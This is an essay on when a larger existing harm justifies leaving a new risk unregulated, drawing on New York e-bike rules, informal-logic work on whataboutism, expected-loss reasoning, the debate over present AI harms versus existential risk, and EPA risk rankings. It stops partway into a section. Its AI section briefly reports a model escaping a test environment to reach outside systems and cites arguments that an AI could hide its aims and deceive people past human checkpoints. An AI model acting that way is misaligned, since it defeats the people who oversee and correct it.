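# When a Larger Existing Harm Is a Valid Argument Against Regulating a New Risk

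## What the argument says and what it leaves unsaid

People who oppose a rule on a new danger often point to an older danger that does more damage. They compare a new virus with influenza, driverless cars with ordinary car crashes, or a possible AI catastrophe with biased software already in use. The older danger is an existing harm, meaning damage that is already happening and can be counted. The

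newer one is a new risk, meaning possible damage from something recent, with little or no record. The comparison is sometimes a good reason to leave the new risk unregulated, but that depends on facts that speakers usually leave out.

A dispute over electric bicycles in New York City is an ordinary case. In June 2025 Mayor Eric Adams announced a speed limit of 15 miles per hour for e-bikes, and City Council member Keith Powers prepared a bill to do the same. Street-safety campaigners answered that cars hurt far more people. *Now Do Cars* (2025), an article from Streetsblog NYC, an outlet that campaigns on the issue, cited police data attributing 99.96 percent of reported pedestrian injuries in the first three months of that year to drivers of cars and trucks, and 0.04 percent to e-bikes. Those shares call for some caution because they add up to exactly 100 percent, which leaves nothing for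 mopeds or ordinary bicycles, and because the article's e-bike share for all of 2024 is ten times higher. The city's chief financial officer gave a much looser figure in *Testimony of New York City Comptroller Brad Lander* (2025), putting e-bikes at less than 3 percent of pedestrian injuries. On any of these figures, e-bikes cause a small share of these injuries.

Supporters of the limit did not really dispute that. Powers had no hard data but said constituents raised the subject at meeting after meeting. One public commenter on the New York City Department of Transportation's *Speed Limits for E-Bikes, E-Scooters, and Pedal-Assist Commercial Bicycles* (2025) described elderly people hit on sidewalks and in crosswalks, and thought a 15 mph limit was too weak to help them.

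### The bare inference

Without its setting, the campaigners' reply has one premise and one conclusion:

- Harm A is larger than risk B.
- Therefore the government should not regulate B.

The conclusion does not follow, because almost every danger is smaller than some other danger. Heart disease kills more Americans than cars do, so the same reasoning would rule out the lower speed limits for cars that the New York campaigners wanted, and only the largest harm in the world would justify a rule. Someone who agrees that cars are worse could equally conclude that the city should slow both cars and e-bikes, which Powers said he was open to.

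In *Fallacies of risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) described a close relative of this inference, which he called the "sheer size fallacy". It holds that people should accept Y because they accept X and Y is a smaller risk. In one of his examples, someone defends a chemical exposure as less dangerous than lightning, but nobody gets to choose between the two. Hansson argued that comparing risks can directly guide a decision only when the things compared are alternatives in the same decision. Someone deciding about a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of doing without one, because those could replace it.

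Hansson added that people seldom accept a risk by itself. They accept a package, such as driving, that includes both the risk and its benefits. Who bears the risk also matters. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* describes a person who can earn a fortune either by taking a risk or by exposing someone else to it. Most people would judge the two choices differently even if the risk were equally large. So a correct ranking of risks by size doesn't settle whether the smaller one is acceptable.

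### Four premises that could fill the gap

People who make the comparison usually have a further premise in mind, and four are common. All four have counterparts in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988), a manual that the American chemical industry's trade association published for plant managers who had to explain toxic emissions to their neighbours. The manual sorts risk comparisons into five ranks by how well an audience is likely to receive them.

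The priority argument adds the premise that effort is limited, so it should go to the larger harm first. Eric McClure, who runs a political action committee for street safety, made this argument when he told Streetsblog NYC that officials were "putting the emphasis in the wrong place". In debates about AI, the same premise supports what *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the Distraction Argument, that concern about hypothetical catastrophes draws attention and resources away from the harms of current systems. In the manual's version, a plant manager says that controlling toxic gas X costs more per life saved than controlling airborne particles would.

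Michael Replogle, a former policy director at the city's transportation department, instead argued that the new thing replaces a more dangerous old one, so restricting it prolongs the old harm. In Streetsblog NYC's *Ex-DOT Official Warns NYC’s ‘Counterproductive’ E-bike Speed Limit Will Curb Biking, Safety* (2025), he warns that a limit would lead fewer people to ride and so make the streets more dangerous. That holds if enough of the people who stop riding would travel by something worse, such as a car. A plant manager makes the same kind of argument when comparing the risk of burning waste with the risk of burying it. Covello and colleagues caution, in discussing that example, that the speaker should not omit an alternative safer than the one on offer.

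The small-addition argument is that the new thing adds little to a danger that already exists. The manual's example is a town with 500 expected cases of lung cancer in a typical year, or 500.15 with the plant's emissions. The speaker also assumes that preventing an addition of that size is not worth the cost, a separate claim that needs its own support.

According to the consistency argument, we should tolerate the smaller harm because we tolerate the larger one. In Streetsblog NYC's *War on Cyclists* (2025), Jon Orcutt of the advocacy group Bike New York asked how a city so permissive toward cars and trucks would make separate limits for bicycles work. Lander pointed to a double standard in enforcement, since police were giving cyclists criminal summonses for violations that would bring a driver only a civil penalty. The plant manager makes the same kind of argument by telling people at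 a public meeting that the emissions are less dangerous than their drive there. Covello and colleagues called this "a false argument, based on a flawed premise". They objected that it treats the drivers as having given up their right to complain, although driving is voluntary, familiar and under the driver's control, and breathing a factory's emissions is none of these.

Their ranking put alternatives such as burning and burying in the second of the five ranks, the 500.15 cases in the third, cost per life saved in the fourth and the drive to the meeting in the last. The ranking is based on their experience of which comparisons neighbours will tolerate. Sandman later wrote that research had not supported all of the manual's conclusions, but that its advice on the worst comparisons had held up. Where the ranking overlaps with Hansson's logical test, the two agree that comparing real alternatives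 in one decision is better than comparing unrelated risks.

The New York opponents used the consistency, priority and displacement arguments within about four weeks, all based on the same fact about cars. One reason such disputes keep repeating is that refuting one of the arguments doesn't refute the others or make the fact about cars any less true.

### Relative privation and "what about?"

In informal logic, the study of everyday argument, rejecting an argument because some other problem is more serious is called the fallacy of relative privation, or the "not as bad as" fallacy. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, gives the example of a listener who texted a radio programme to say that President Trump wanted to ban certain flavours of vape and to ask, what about guns? If the listener meant that the government should leave vaping alone because it had done nothing about guns, Bowell says,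 the message may also contain a false dilemma, since a government can act on both.

Bowell takes it as evident that the resources for both exist. That is plausible for two statutes, but it is still an assumption about what governments can do at once, and the priority argument depends on such assumptions. New York's later history supports Bowell's reading in at least one case, since the city was addressing both harms in the same autumn. *Mamdani proposal would lower speed limit in New York City* (Chayes, 2026) reported in September that a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had proposed lower speed limits for general traffic, down to 20 mph in some neighbourhoods. On December 3 the City Council voted to ban e-bikes and e-scooters capable of assisted speeds of 25 mph and faster (Bicycle Retailer, *NYC Council votes to prohibit electric bikes capable of speeds 25 mph*, 2026).

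Some comparisons fail on the facts because the supposedly smaller danger is not smaller. Bowell declines to class the familiar comparisons of COVID-19 with influenza or road deaths as relative privation, because the pandemic was itself among the worst things to happen to humanity in recent times.

"What about guns?" also belongs to a wider family of replies called whataboutism. Critics usually accuse such replies of *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), the mistake of rejecting a claim because the person making it does not live up to it. O'Connell (2020), in *Whataboutery*, analyses a slightly different pattern, in which one person condemns A and calls for action, and another replies that B is equally bad, so anyone who condemns A should also condemn B and act on it. O'Connell argues that when this reply is a fallacy, it is a red herring, a change of subject. But it is not always a fallacy,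 and people sometimes accuse others of whataboutism to hide their own political commitments.

The philosophers who defend some of these replies have offered several tests for telling the good ones from the bad. Bowell looks at the conclusion the speaker draws. In March 2020 the journalist Owen Jones noted that the coronavirus had killed a little over 3,000 people, while air pollution was killing seven million a year. He concluded that governments should treat the climate crisis with the same urgency, not that they were doing too much about the virus, and Bowell counts this as a good argument. She also gives the example of a boy who refuses to tidy his room because his brother has not had to tidy his. The boy may be right that he is being treated unfairly, but his room still needs tidying.

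Barceló Aspeitia (2020) argues in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* that the better whataboutist replies are meant to voice a suspicion that the other side has not given its real reasons. In his example, from a television drama, a wedding planner refuses a gay couple on religious grounds, and a lawyer gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people, whom her religion also condemns. A promise to turn away divorced people in future would not satisfy the lawyer, who doubts that religion was the planner's reason in the first place. Such a reply is legitimate if the suspicion is justified. An earlier blog post of his, republished by Biopolitical Philosophy as *Whataboutisms, Exclusion and Silencing* (2022), adds a condition that bears directly on regulation. The suspicion has a basis when limited resources alone do not explain why someone left the other case out.

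The New York campaigners had some reason to doubt that officials had based the e-bike limit on injury statistics. In June 2024, the state gave the city power to lower its general speed limit to 20 mph. Streetsblog NYC reported that a year later the transportation department had changed limits on less than 1 percent of streets. When reporters asked Adams about cars, he seemed not to know that he had this power. This is a criticism of the officials, but it does not show whether the e-bike limit would prevent injuries.

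Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, come closest to Hansson. They start from the premise that a reason for doing something is always a reason for doing it rather than something else, so a "what about" reply can be a fair request to consider a neglected alternative. The reply fails when the alternative does not compete with the original claim. In their example, one resident in a neighbourhood Facebook thread asked drivers to watch for cyclists, and another brought up cyclists' misbehaviour. The second complaint may be true, but drivers have to watch for cyclists regardless. Casey and Aikin also observe that judging a harm differs from ranking harms, and that ranking requires examining each harm separately first. A legislature therefore has to look into a new risk before it can know where the risk ranks.

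### What "larger" measures

"Larger" can refer to several quantities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical senses of "risk", and the standard one in many disciplines is an expected value: the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. With deaths as the measure of severity, the result is an expected number of deaths. Where several outcomes are possible, the expected loss is the sum over all of them:

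expected loss = (probability₁ × severity₁) + (probability₂ × severity₂) + …

A machine that kills 100 people every year has an expected loss of 100 deaths a year. So does a machine with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people.

The base rate of a harm is how often it has occurred so far. For the machine that kills steadily, this is clear after a year or two. The other machine has about a 97 percent chance of running for thirty years without an accident (0.999 multiplied by itself thirty times), so its base rate will very probably be zero for a generation. It differs in its tail severity, meaning how bad its rare worst outcomes are. Statisticians call a harm fat-tailed when a few extreme events make up most of the total, which makes past averages misleading. Jones's figure of 3,000 deaths was correct in March 2020, but the pandemic went on to kill millions.

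Another difficulty with a new risk is that its probability has to be estimated, so a comparison of 40,000 recorded deaths with 100 expected deaths is between a count and a forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the failure rate of a familiar component, which engineers can infer from long experience, with experts' estimates for a new type of component, which need continual updating.

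Absolute risk is the total expected damage from a source, while marginal risk is the damage it adds compared with a baseline, the situation without it. Suppose that e-bikes injure 40 pedestrians a year, and that without e-bikes some of the riders would drive instead and injure 60. The absolute risk of e-bikes is then 40 injuries a year, but their marginal risk is 40 − 60 = −20, so a ban would lead to 20 more injuries a year. If the riders would otherwise have walked and injured nobody, the marginal risk is 40. The displacement argument therefore depends on which baseline is correct.

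In the manual's lung cancer example, the plant's emissions replace nothing, and their marginal risk is 0.15 cases a year, or about one case every seven years. That is 0.03 percent of the town's 500 cases. The share sounds negligible, and it would be even smaller if the town had more smokers, although the plant would still cause the same number of cancers. Whether to prevent them depends on what prevention costs.

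### Where the next $10 million does more good

The priority argument is about where effort should go, and total damage is the wrong quantity for deciding that. For example, an official might have $10 million to spend on either an existing harm that kills 40,000 people a year or a new risk expected to kill 100. The table gives two invented sets of figures for the lives the money would save.

| | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved by the next $10 million, original figures | Lives saved by the next $10 million, figures reversed |
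|---|---|---|---|
| Existing harm | 40,000 | 2 | 20 |
| New risk | 100 | 20 | 2 |

On the original figures, saving a life costs $5 million if the official spends the money on the existing harm and $500,000 if it goes to the new risk. An official who chose the existing harm because it is 400 times larger would save 18 fewer people. Decades of work on a familiar harm may have used up the cheap remedies, while nobody has yet tried the cheap remedies for a new one. But the existing harm can be the better target if governments have neglected it or if no one knows what would reduce the new risk.

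With the figures reversed, the next $10 million saves 20 people if spent on the existing harm and 2 if spent on the new risk. This is the fact that was missing from the priority argument, which still requires two others.

The first unstated premise is a shared budget, meaning that the money, staff or attention the new rule would use could serve the existing harm instead. The second is that the savings are actually transferred. This depends on fungibility, the degree to which effort saved on one risk can be, and is, transferred to another. Let *f* be the share of the $10 million that reaches the existing harm if the official drops the programme on the new risk. Dropping it loses 2 lives and saves 20 × *f*, assuming that each dollar moved does equal good. The decision therefore saves more lives than it loses only if more than a tenth of the money reaches the existing harm. If only a twentieth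 does, the decision saves one person and loses two. On the original figures, 2 × *f* would have to exceed 20, which is impossible because *f* cannot be greater than 1, so the priority argument fails even if all the money is transferred.

Knowing the share of New York's injuries that cars cause does little to help an official estimate what another hour of work on cars would achieve. A more useful figure, which Streetsblog NYC took from the advocacy group Transportation Alternatives, is the 22 percent fall in traffic deaths after the city cut its general speed limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2014. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the new limit from that of other changes in the same years, but it is at least evidence about a specific measure. The local record on fungibility, meaning whether attention moves from one risk to another, is discouraging. For the year after June 2024, the city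 had no 15 mph e-bike limit to write or enforce, yet it barely used its power to slow cars. One year in one city settles little, and answering the general question requires larger bodies of evidence.

Regulating a new risk does not always draw on the same budget as reducing the larger harm, either. *NYC Council poised to pass sweeping e-bike safety measures including speed limits* (Gonella, 2026) reported that, before the December 2026 vote, delivery workers warned that the ban on the fastest e-bikes would bring more police stops, racial profiling and job losses. Those objections are serious, and they would be equally serious if cars were harmless. The wages a courier lost would not have paid for a safer crossing. Police time is shared, however, because an officer who is writing a summons for a cyclist cannot stop a speeding driver at that moment. The priority argument is therefore stronger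 against a police crackdown on riders than against another bill in the same package, which stops shops from selling or renting out the faster bikes.

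## The case for dealing with documented AI harms first

Debates about AI contain a well-developed version of the priority argument. Its supporters say governments should deal with the damage AI systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, fraud and discrimination, before turning to the possibility that a future system will escape human control and wipe out humanity. Writers on AI usually call that danger existential risk.

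Most statements of this view responded to one of two waves of alarm about AI. The first began in the spring of 2023 with an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. More than a hundred AI professors, along with industry executives, then signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* responded with an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The second wave came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent. Over the next two months, the science writer Philip Ball, the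 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick each restated the case for dealing with present harms first.

These writers give several separate reasons, and someone can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Better evidence

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, base their case mainly on the quality of the evidence. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They want policy to follow research that outsiders can check. In their view, many of the papers behind the talk of all-powerful machines can't be checked because they come from companies that keep their data secret. Ball makes a similar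 complaint about Hubinger's 10 percent in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), where he says the number seems "plucked out of thin air".

Two cases show why evidence matters to a regulator. The Dutch tax authority used AI risk profiles to wrongly accuse families of fraud, and pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty by demanding large repayments. An American health system used an algorithm to allocate care by need, but the algorithm measured need by past spending. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so it underestimated how ill they were. Once somebody has found a fault like that, a legislator can write a rule against it and later measure whether the damage fell, but nobody can do either for a catastrophe that has never happened.

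Both cases come from *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay by Brauner and Chan, two researchers who helped to organise the extinction statement. They don't dispute that present harms have better evidence. Good evidence supports confidence that a remedy will work, which is an advantage when money is short, but it is little help in judging how large the other danger is. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) add that how much proof to demand should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a failing heart is so much worse than running an unnecessary test.

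Some AI harms that were speculative in 2023 have also become better documented since then. Bender and Hanna wrote that language models cannot reason, which is now out of date. Mollick, who shares their worry about attention, calls AI "a superhuman researcher at this point" in Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to this episode, which Ball thought was a feeble answer. The episode is a long way from extinction, but it is a recorded event of roughly the kind that people worried about loss of control had predicted.

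Some of the harms on the other list are forecasts, too. Mollick says that AI will affect jobs and that governments need a policy for it now. Marcus grants in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) that the effects on employment have so far been smaller than some people expected. A policy on job losses may well be wise, but the case for it is that the losses are likely and close, which is a weaker claim than saying they have already happened.

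### Victims who exist now

The people in the Dutch case are identifiable and have a claim against the government that wronged them. They can ask for their money back and for the practice to stop, and their claim is no weaker if some other danger is larger. *Nature*'s critics and defenders could agree on this.

Meredith Whittaker, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, says that arguments about existential risk implicitly ask us to wait until "the people who are most privileged now" are threatened before a risk counts as big enough (quoted in Belshaw, *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*). The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* similarly calls the focus on imagined risks a disservice to the people the technology affects today.

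BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes how this neglect could come about. Privacy breaches and biased software seem trivial compared with human annihilation, so people start to ask why anyone should bother with them. That would be Hansson's sheer size fallacy in reverse, since people would be dismissing the documented harm. The complaint is fair when people actually reason this way, but it doesn't justify neglecting the larger danger, and an AI catastrophe would harm low-wage workers too.

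### Who gains from talk of doom

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded Hanna's institute, has long argued that the alarm serves the people who build AI. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), she wrote that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, was driving AI research and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives market unreliable products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while they lobby for self-regulation, so that nobody holds them liable under existing law. She calls the result regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that restrain it.

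The philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists made a related argument about the 2023 statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gather power and wealth, and that the executives who signed the statement were in the best position to do that. They added that the rules the executives proposed against rogue AI would have strengthened that position further.

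Other writers reach a similar conclusion without accusing anyone of bad faith. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but he cites a warning from the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe that their claims may create a smokescreen, intentionally or not. Marcus also believes that many people at these companies mean what they say. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of warnings has, on balance, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors hear that a technology could end the world and conclude that it must be worth a great deal.

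It is difficult to know how much weight to give this charge. A company can profit from a true warning, so the motive has little bearing on the size of the risk. Brauner and Chan also point out that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry. If the charge is right, the natural conclusion is to distrust rules that AI companies write for themselves. Gebru wants the courts to hold those companies liable, which would mean more regulation of AI. An industry lobbyist who uses her argument to oppose a safety law is using it for nearly the opposite of its purpose.

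### One remedy for both kinds of risk

Another reason is more ambitious. If fixing present harms also reduces the chance of a future catastrophe, then putting them first costs very little.

The most detailed version is a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by four AI researchers, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They start from how one species drives another to extinction, which they say happens through competition for resources, through hunting, or through changes to the climate or habitat. For AI, they argue, each of these routes contains "natural checkpoints" at which people could see the danger coming and stop it:

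- AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and networks. It could dispense with them only in a fully automated economy, from mining to shipping, and that would take many visible steps to build.
- It cannot hunt people unless a government gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments should refuse to do that in any case, because a stupid machine in charge of such weapons would be dangerous too.
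- Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build.

The essay also considers the possibility that an AI might manipulate people into doing these things for it. It proposes tackling the manipulation that already happens, such as scams that use AI, by teaching people to recognise it and building tools against it. Lazar and colleagues doubt that institutions that won't do the hard work on current harms could be trusted with future ones. They want institutions that reduce current harms and are ready for future ones.

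However, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that an AI without robots could still get people to act for it if it were good enough at deception, and that it might hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them. In that case, the checkpoints would exist but nobody would recognise them. The Hugging Face episode is a small test of whether people would intervene. Ball reports that, in the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view, OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. He adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention". This supports the essay's claim that people had the means to intervene, but it also shows that they failed to use it.

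Brauner and Chan agree that remedies overlap, although they rank the risks differently. They argue that both kinds of harm arise because engineers cannot yet make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and because competition pushes companies to release systems before checking that they do. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. Audits are the clearest example of a shared remedy, since they have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also catch a system that evades human control.

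But the overlap is partial, as both sides admit. Richards and colleagues note that limits on the open release of AI models make sense if the worry is an uncontrollable AI, but could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to break up monopolies. Conversely, removing offensive material from training data may reduce bias but do nothing about loss of control.

The essay also claims that putting existential risk first may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". This seems too strong. Audits and oversight of computing power would help with present harms even if a government adopted them for fear of extinction, so work on either risk can help with the other. Where the remedies are the same, it matters much less which risk comes first.

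### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Torben Swoboda and six co-authors turned the popular complaint about distraction into an explicit argument. It has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment in AI; technology executives who dominate policy debates while asking for self-regulation; AI companies that frame public discussion around future risks; and political leaders who aim their bills at future AI.
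2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

If both premises are true, it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For each effect, the paper examines whether it exists, whether that talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
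|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Not shown. Investment could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate and seek self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil society also take part | Their existing power explains it better. Tobacco and energy executives dominated debates by playing risks down | It could, but for-profit industries commonly resist regulation |
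| Companies frame debate around the future | Limited evidence. Google publicly called its image generator's biased output unacceptable | Doubtful. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI restricted staff from raising risks with regulators at all | Somewhat, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not. They have also acted on deepfakes, bias and fraud | The evidence points the other way. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

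Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that one side can sometimes gain attention and resources without the other losing them. They concede that the talk could cause some distraction, but find the claim that it does so "largely unsupported". One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. That may matter to readers who take the argument about who gains seriously, though it doesn't make the objections any weaker.

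Their objections to the causal claims are persuasive. If ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm, the two would have risen together even if neither affected the other. The evidence about companies is weaker. One public apology for a faulty product shows that Google cares about its reputation, but it is little evidence of what the company's lobbyists ask for.

### What a defender could reply

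A defender of dealing with present harms first could accept most of this criticism and keep the position. The paper tests whether talk of extinction has distracted people so far. The priority argument is about the next decision, such as which bill a committee should take up this session or what a regulator's ten new investigators should work on. Even if talk of existential risk has done no damage, those investigators might still do more good by working on fraud.

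The defender could also question the baseline. The paper cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald which found that interest in present harms held steady or grew as the alarm spread. But ChatGPT introduced AI to a huge public that year, and interest in its everyday harms might have grown even faster if extinction had not been competing for headlines, so the growth doesn't rule out distraction. Searches and donations also don't measure enforcement, which Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, was concerned with when she objected to the pause letter. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she says that it distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

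This reply makes the position harder to refute but also harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the pause letter. The defender would need evidence that the priority argument's premises hold for a particular office or budget.

### Present harms first, or the new risk never

Many of these writers argue only that present harms should come first, though opponents of a law on catastrophic AI risk sometimes cite them as allies. Lazar and colleagues write that extreme future risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it", and they endorse precautionary steps against harms that have not yet happened. Richards and colleagues say that research on existential risk should continue, but they object to making it a global priority. Mollick says, "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but complains that it gets all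 the attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still to understand the existential one.

Bender and Hanna call the danger of extinction imaginary, and if they are right, a rule aimed at it would have no benefit to weigh against its burdens. Marcus calls end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies, although he expects superintelligent machines to arrive eventually and thinks that AI poses many real risks. Ball wants urgent legislation because of problems such as fraud and deepfakes. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says the real answer to the alarm concerns how the industry has framed the debate, not the probabilities. That answer gives no reason to revise the probabilities, and as Häggström argues, much depends on them. There is a strong case for moving the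 money elsewhere if existential risk is a ghost story, as Whittaker has called it, but somebody has to work on the risk if it is real.

Dealing with present harms "first" can mean giving them the larger share of effort, as Brookings recommends, which leaves room for a law on the new risk. It can also mean that governments do nothing about the new risk until they have finished with the existing harm. Since nobody expects fraud or discrimination to end, governments that followed the second meaning would in practice never act on the new risk. A politician who opposes a safety bill on these grounds has to rely on the second meaning, which most of the writers above don't argue for.

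### Whether effort is scarce and shared

Price and Connelly call it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. But Richards and colleagues had already argued that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people tend to take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They point out that societies spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, a known existential risk, because making it a major priority would divert resources from more pressing problems such as climate change.

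The answer is right that effort is scarce, but the priority argument also requires that the two causes share a budget that does not grow when either attracts more interest. Häggström considers two possibilities if work on existential risk gains ten units of attention. If the total for all of AI's social effects is fixed, work on present harms loses ten. If the alarm instead draws in fifteen new units from people who had never thought about AI, work on present harms gains five. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with the safety side, calls the choice between them an empirical question and says that the early studies, which lean towards the second, are not conclusive.

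The answer probably depends on the resource. A legislative committee has a fixed number of hearing days, and a regulator with a handful of AI specialists cannot put the same person on two cases at once. Public attention and donations are less fixed, because a frightening story can attract people who would otherwise have given their time or money to something unrelated to AI.

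## Ranking risks by lives saved per dollar

Economists who study regulation base the priority argument on what the next dollar would achieve, not on which harm is larger. This became a practical question in the United States in the 1980s, when officials began to compare risks they had always handled under separate laws. The comparisons have favoured action on new risks over familiar ones more often than opponents of new rules might expect.

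### Thirty-one environmental problems

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked roughly 75 of its managers and specialists to compare the problems the agency might work on. The EPA's Office of Policy Analysis published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. The office's director, Morgenstern (1987), explained the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*.

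The staff divided the field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. Four groups then spent about nine months ranking them, each by one kind of damage: cancer, other illness, harm to ecosystems, and losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. The staff did not combine the lists, which would have required weighing different kinds of harm against each other, such as cancers against the death of a river.

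Much of the ranking was informed guesswork. For toxic air pollutants, the staff had reasonably good data on about 30 chemicals, which together posed a moderately high health risk, but little or no data on hundreds or even thousands of others. The 30 might have been a small part of the problem, or they might have been the worst of it if the EPA had studied the most dangerous chemicals first.

Participants were still confident that the broad differences were real, and the agency's effort did not match them. Indoor radon (a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground), global warming and the thinning of the ozone layer posed relatively high risks and got little attention. Hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks got a lot of attention for medium or low risks. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own experts' estimates. Morgenstern listed radon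 and global warming among the problems that people had only recently discovered or begun to take seriously, so in these cases comparing risks was an argument for doing more about the newer risks.

But the staff had ranked only the size of the risks. They deliberately left out what each would cost to reduce and whether anyone knew how, so the lists could not show where more money would do the most good. Morgenstern suspected that it would do more good in the neglected areas, because the first actions against any problem usually achieve the most per dollar, and because even research and public education probably achieve a lot for their cost when nobody has worked on a serious problem. He acknowledged that his office had not done the analysis to confirm this.

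The rankings also measured only the risk that remained under existing controls. Industrial water pollution looked like a small health threat partly because the country had spent heavily on controlling it, and it might have grown again if the spending had stopped. Such a ranking therefore helps in deciding where to add effort, but it is a poor guide to where to cut it.

A committee of outside scientists later reviewed the exercise and moved it closer to the economists' question. Its first recommendation, in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), was that the agency pursue the best opportunities for reducing risk. A large risk that nobody can reduce would rank low on that test.

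### Breyer's proposal to move the money

Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, argued in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* for an institution that would act on such comparisons. One of his examples was a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire that had come before his own court. According to Zubler (1994), a review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, the dispute was over an extra $9.3 million of cleanup. The extra work would have raised the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat the site's dirt from 70 to 245, although the site was a swamp and no children ate dirt there.

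Breyer called this tunnel vision, meaning that an agency pursues its own task past the point where the effort makes sense. He also complained that publicity and politics decided almost at random which risks agencies took up, and that different agencies spent very different amounts to save a life. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2 billion.

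Cabin fires kill far fewer than 42,000 people, so the money spent to save one life under the waste rule could not have saved that many under the cabin rule, even though those figures suggest it could. Once everyone has a cheap remedy, there is no one left to give it to, and the past average cost per life saved does not show how many more lives could be saved at that price.

Breyer proposed a small group of senior civil servants with authority over several agencies. *Judge Breyer's Prescription for Risk* (1994), a hostile but detailed account in the environmentalist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, says the group could move money from toxic waste programmes to vaccination or prenatal care. The group would also be partly insulated from public and congressional pressure. Joe Biden, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" at his confirmation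 hearings. But Breyer had argued in his book that Congress and the public would find a single group with published criteria easier to follow than many scattered decisions.

The newsletter mocked the idea that the country could not afford to both clean up toxic waste and vaccinate its children. Bowell would probably call that a false dilemma too. Breyer could reply that however rich the country is, $9.3 million would still do more good spent on a clinic than on cleaning up an empty swamp, and I don't see an answer to that in the newsletter.

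The reply depends on the money reaching the clinic, so Breyer wanted a body with the power to send it there. Stephen Williams, another federal appeals judge, doubted that such a body could overcome the political forces that distort risk regulation. In *Squaring the Vicious Circle*, Williams also noted the criticism that Breyer's table of costs per life included rules that the EPA or the courts had rejected. Two years later, a more ambitious set of figures had the same problem.

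### What a year of life costs

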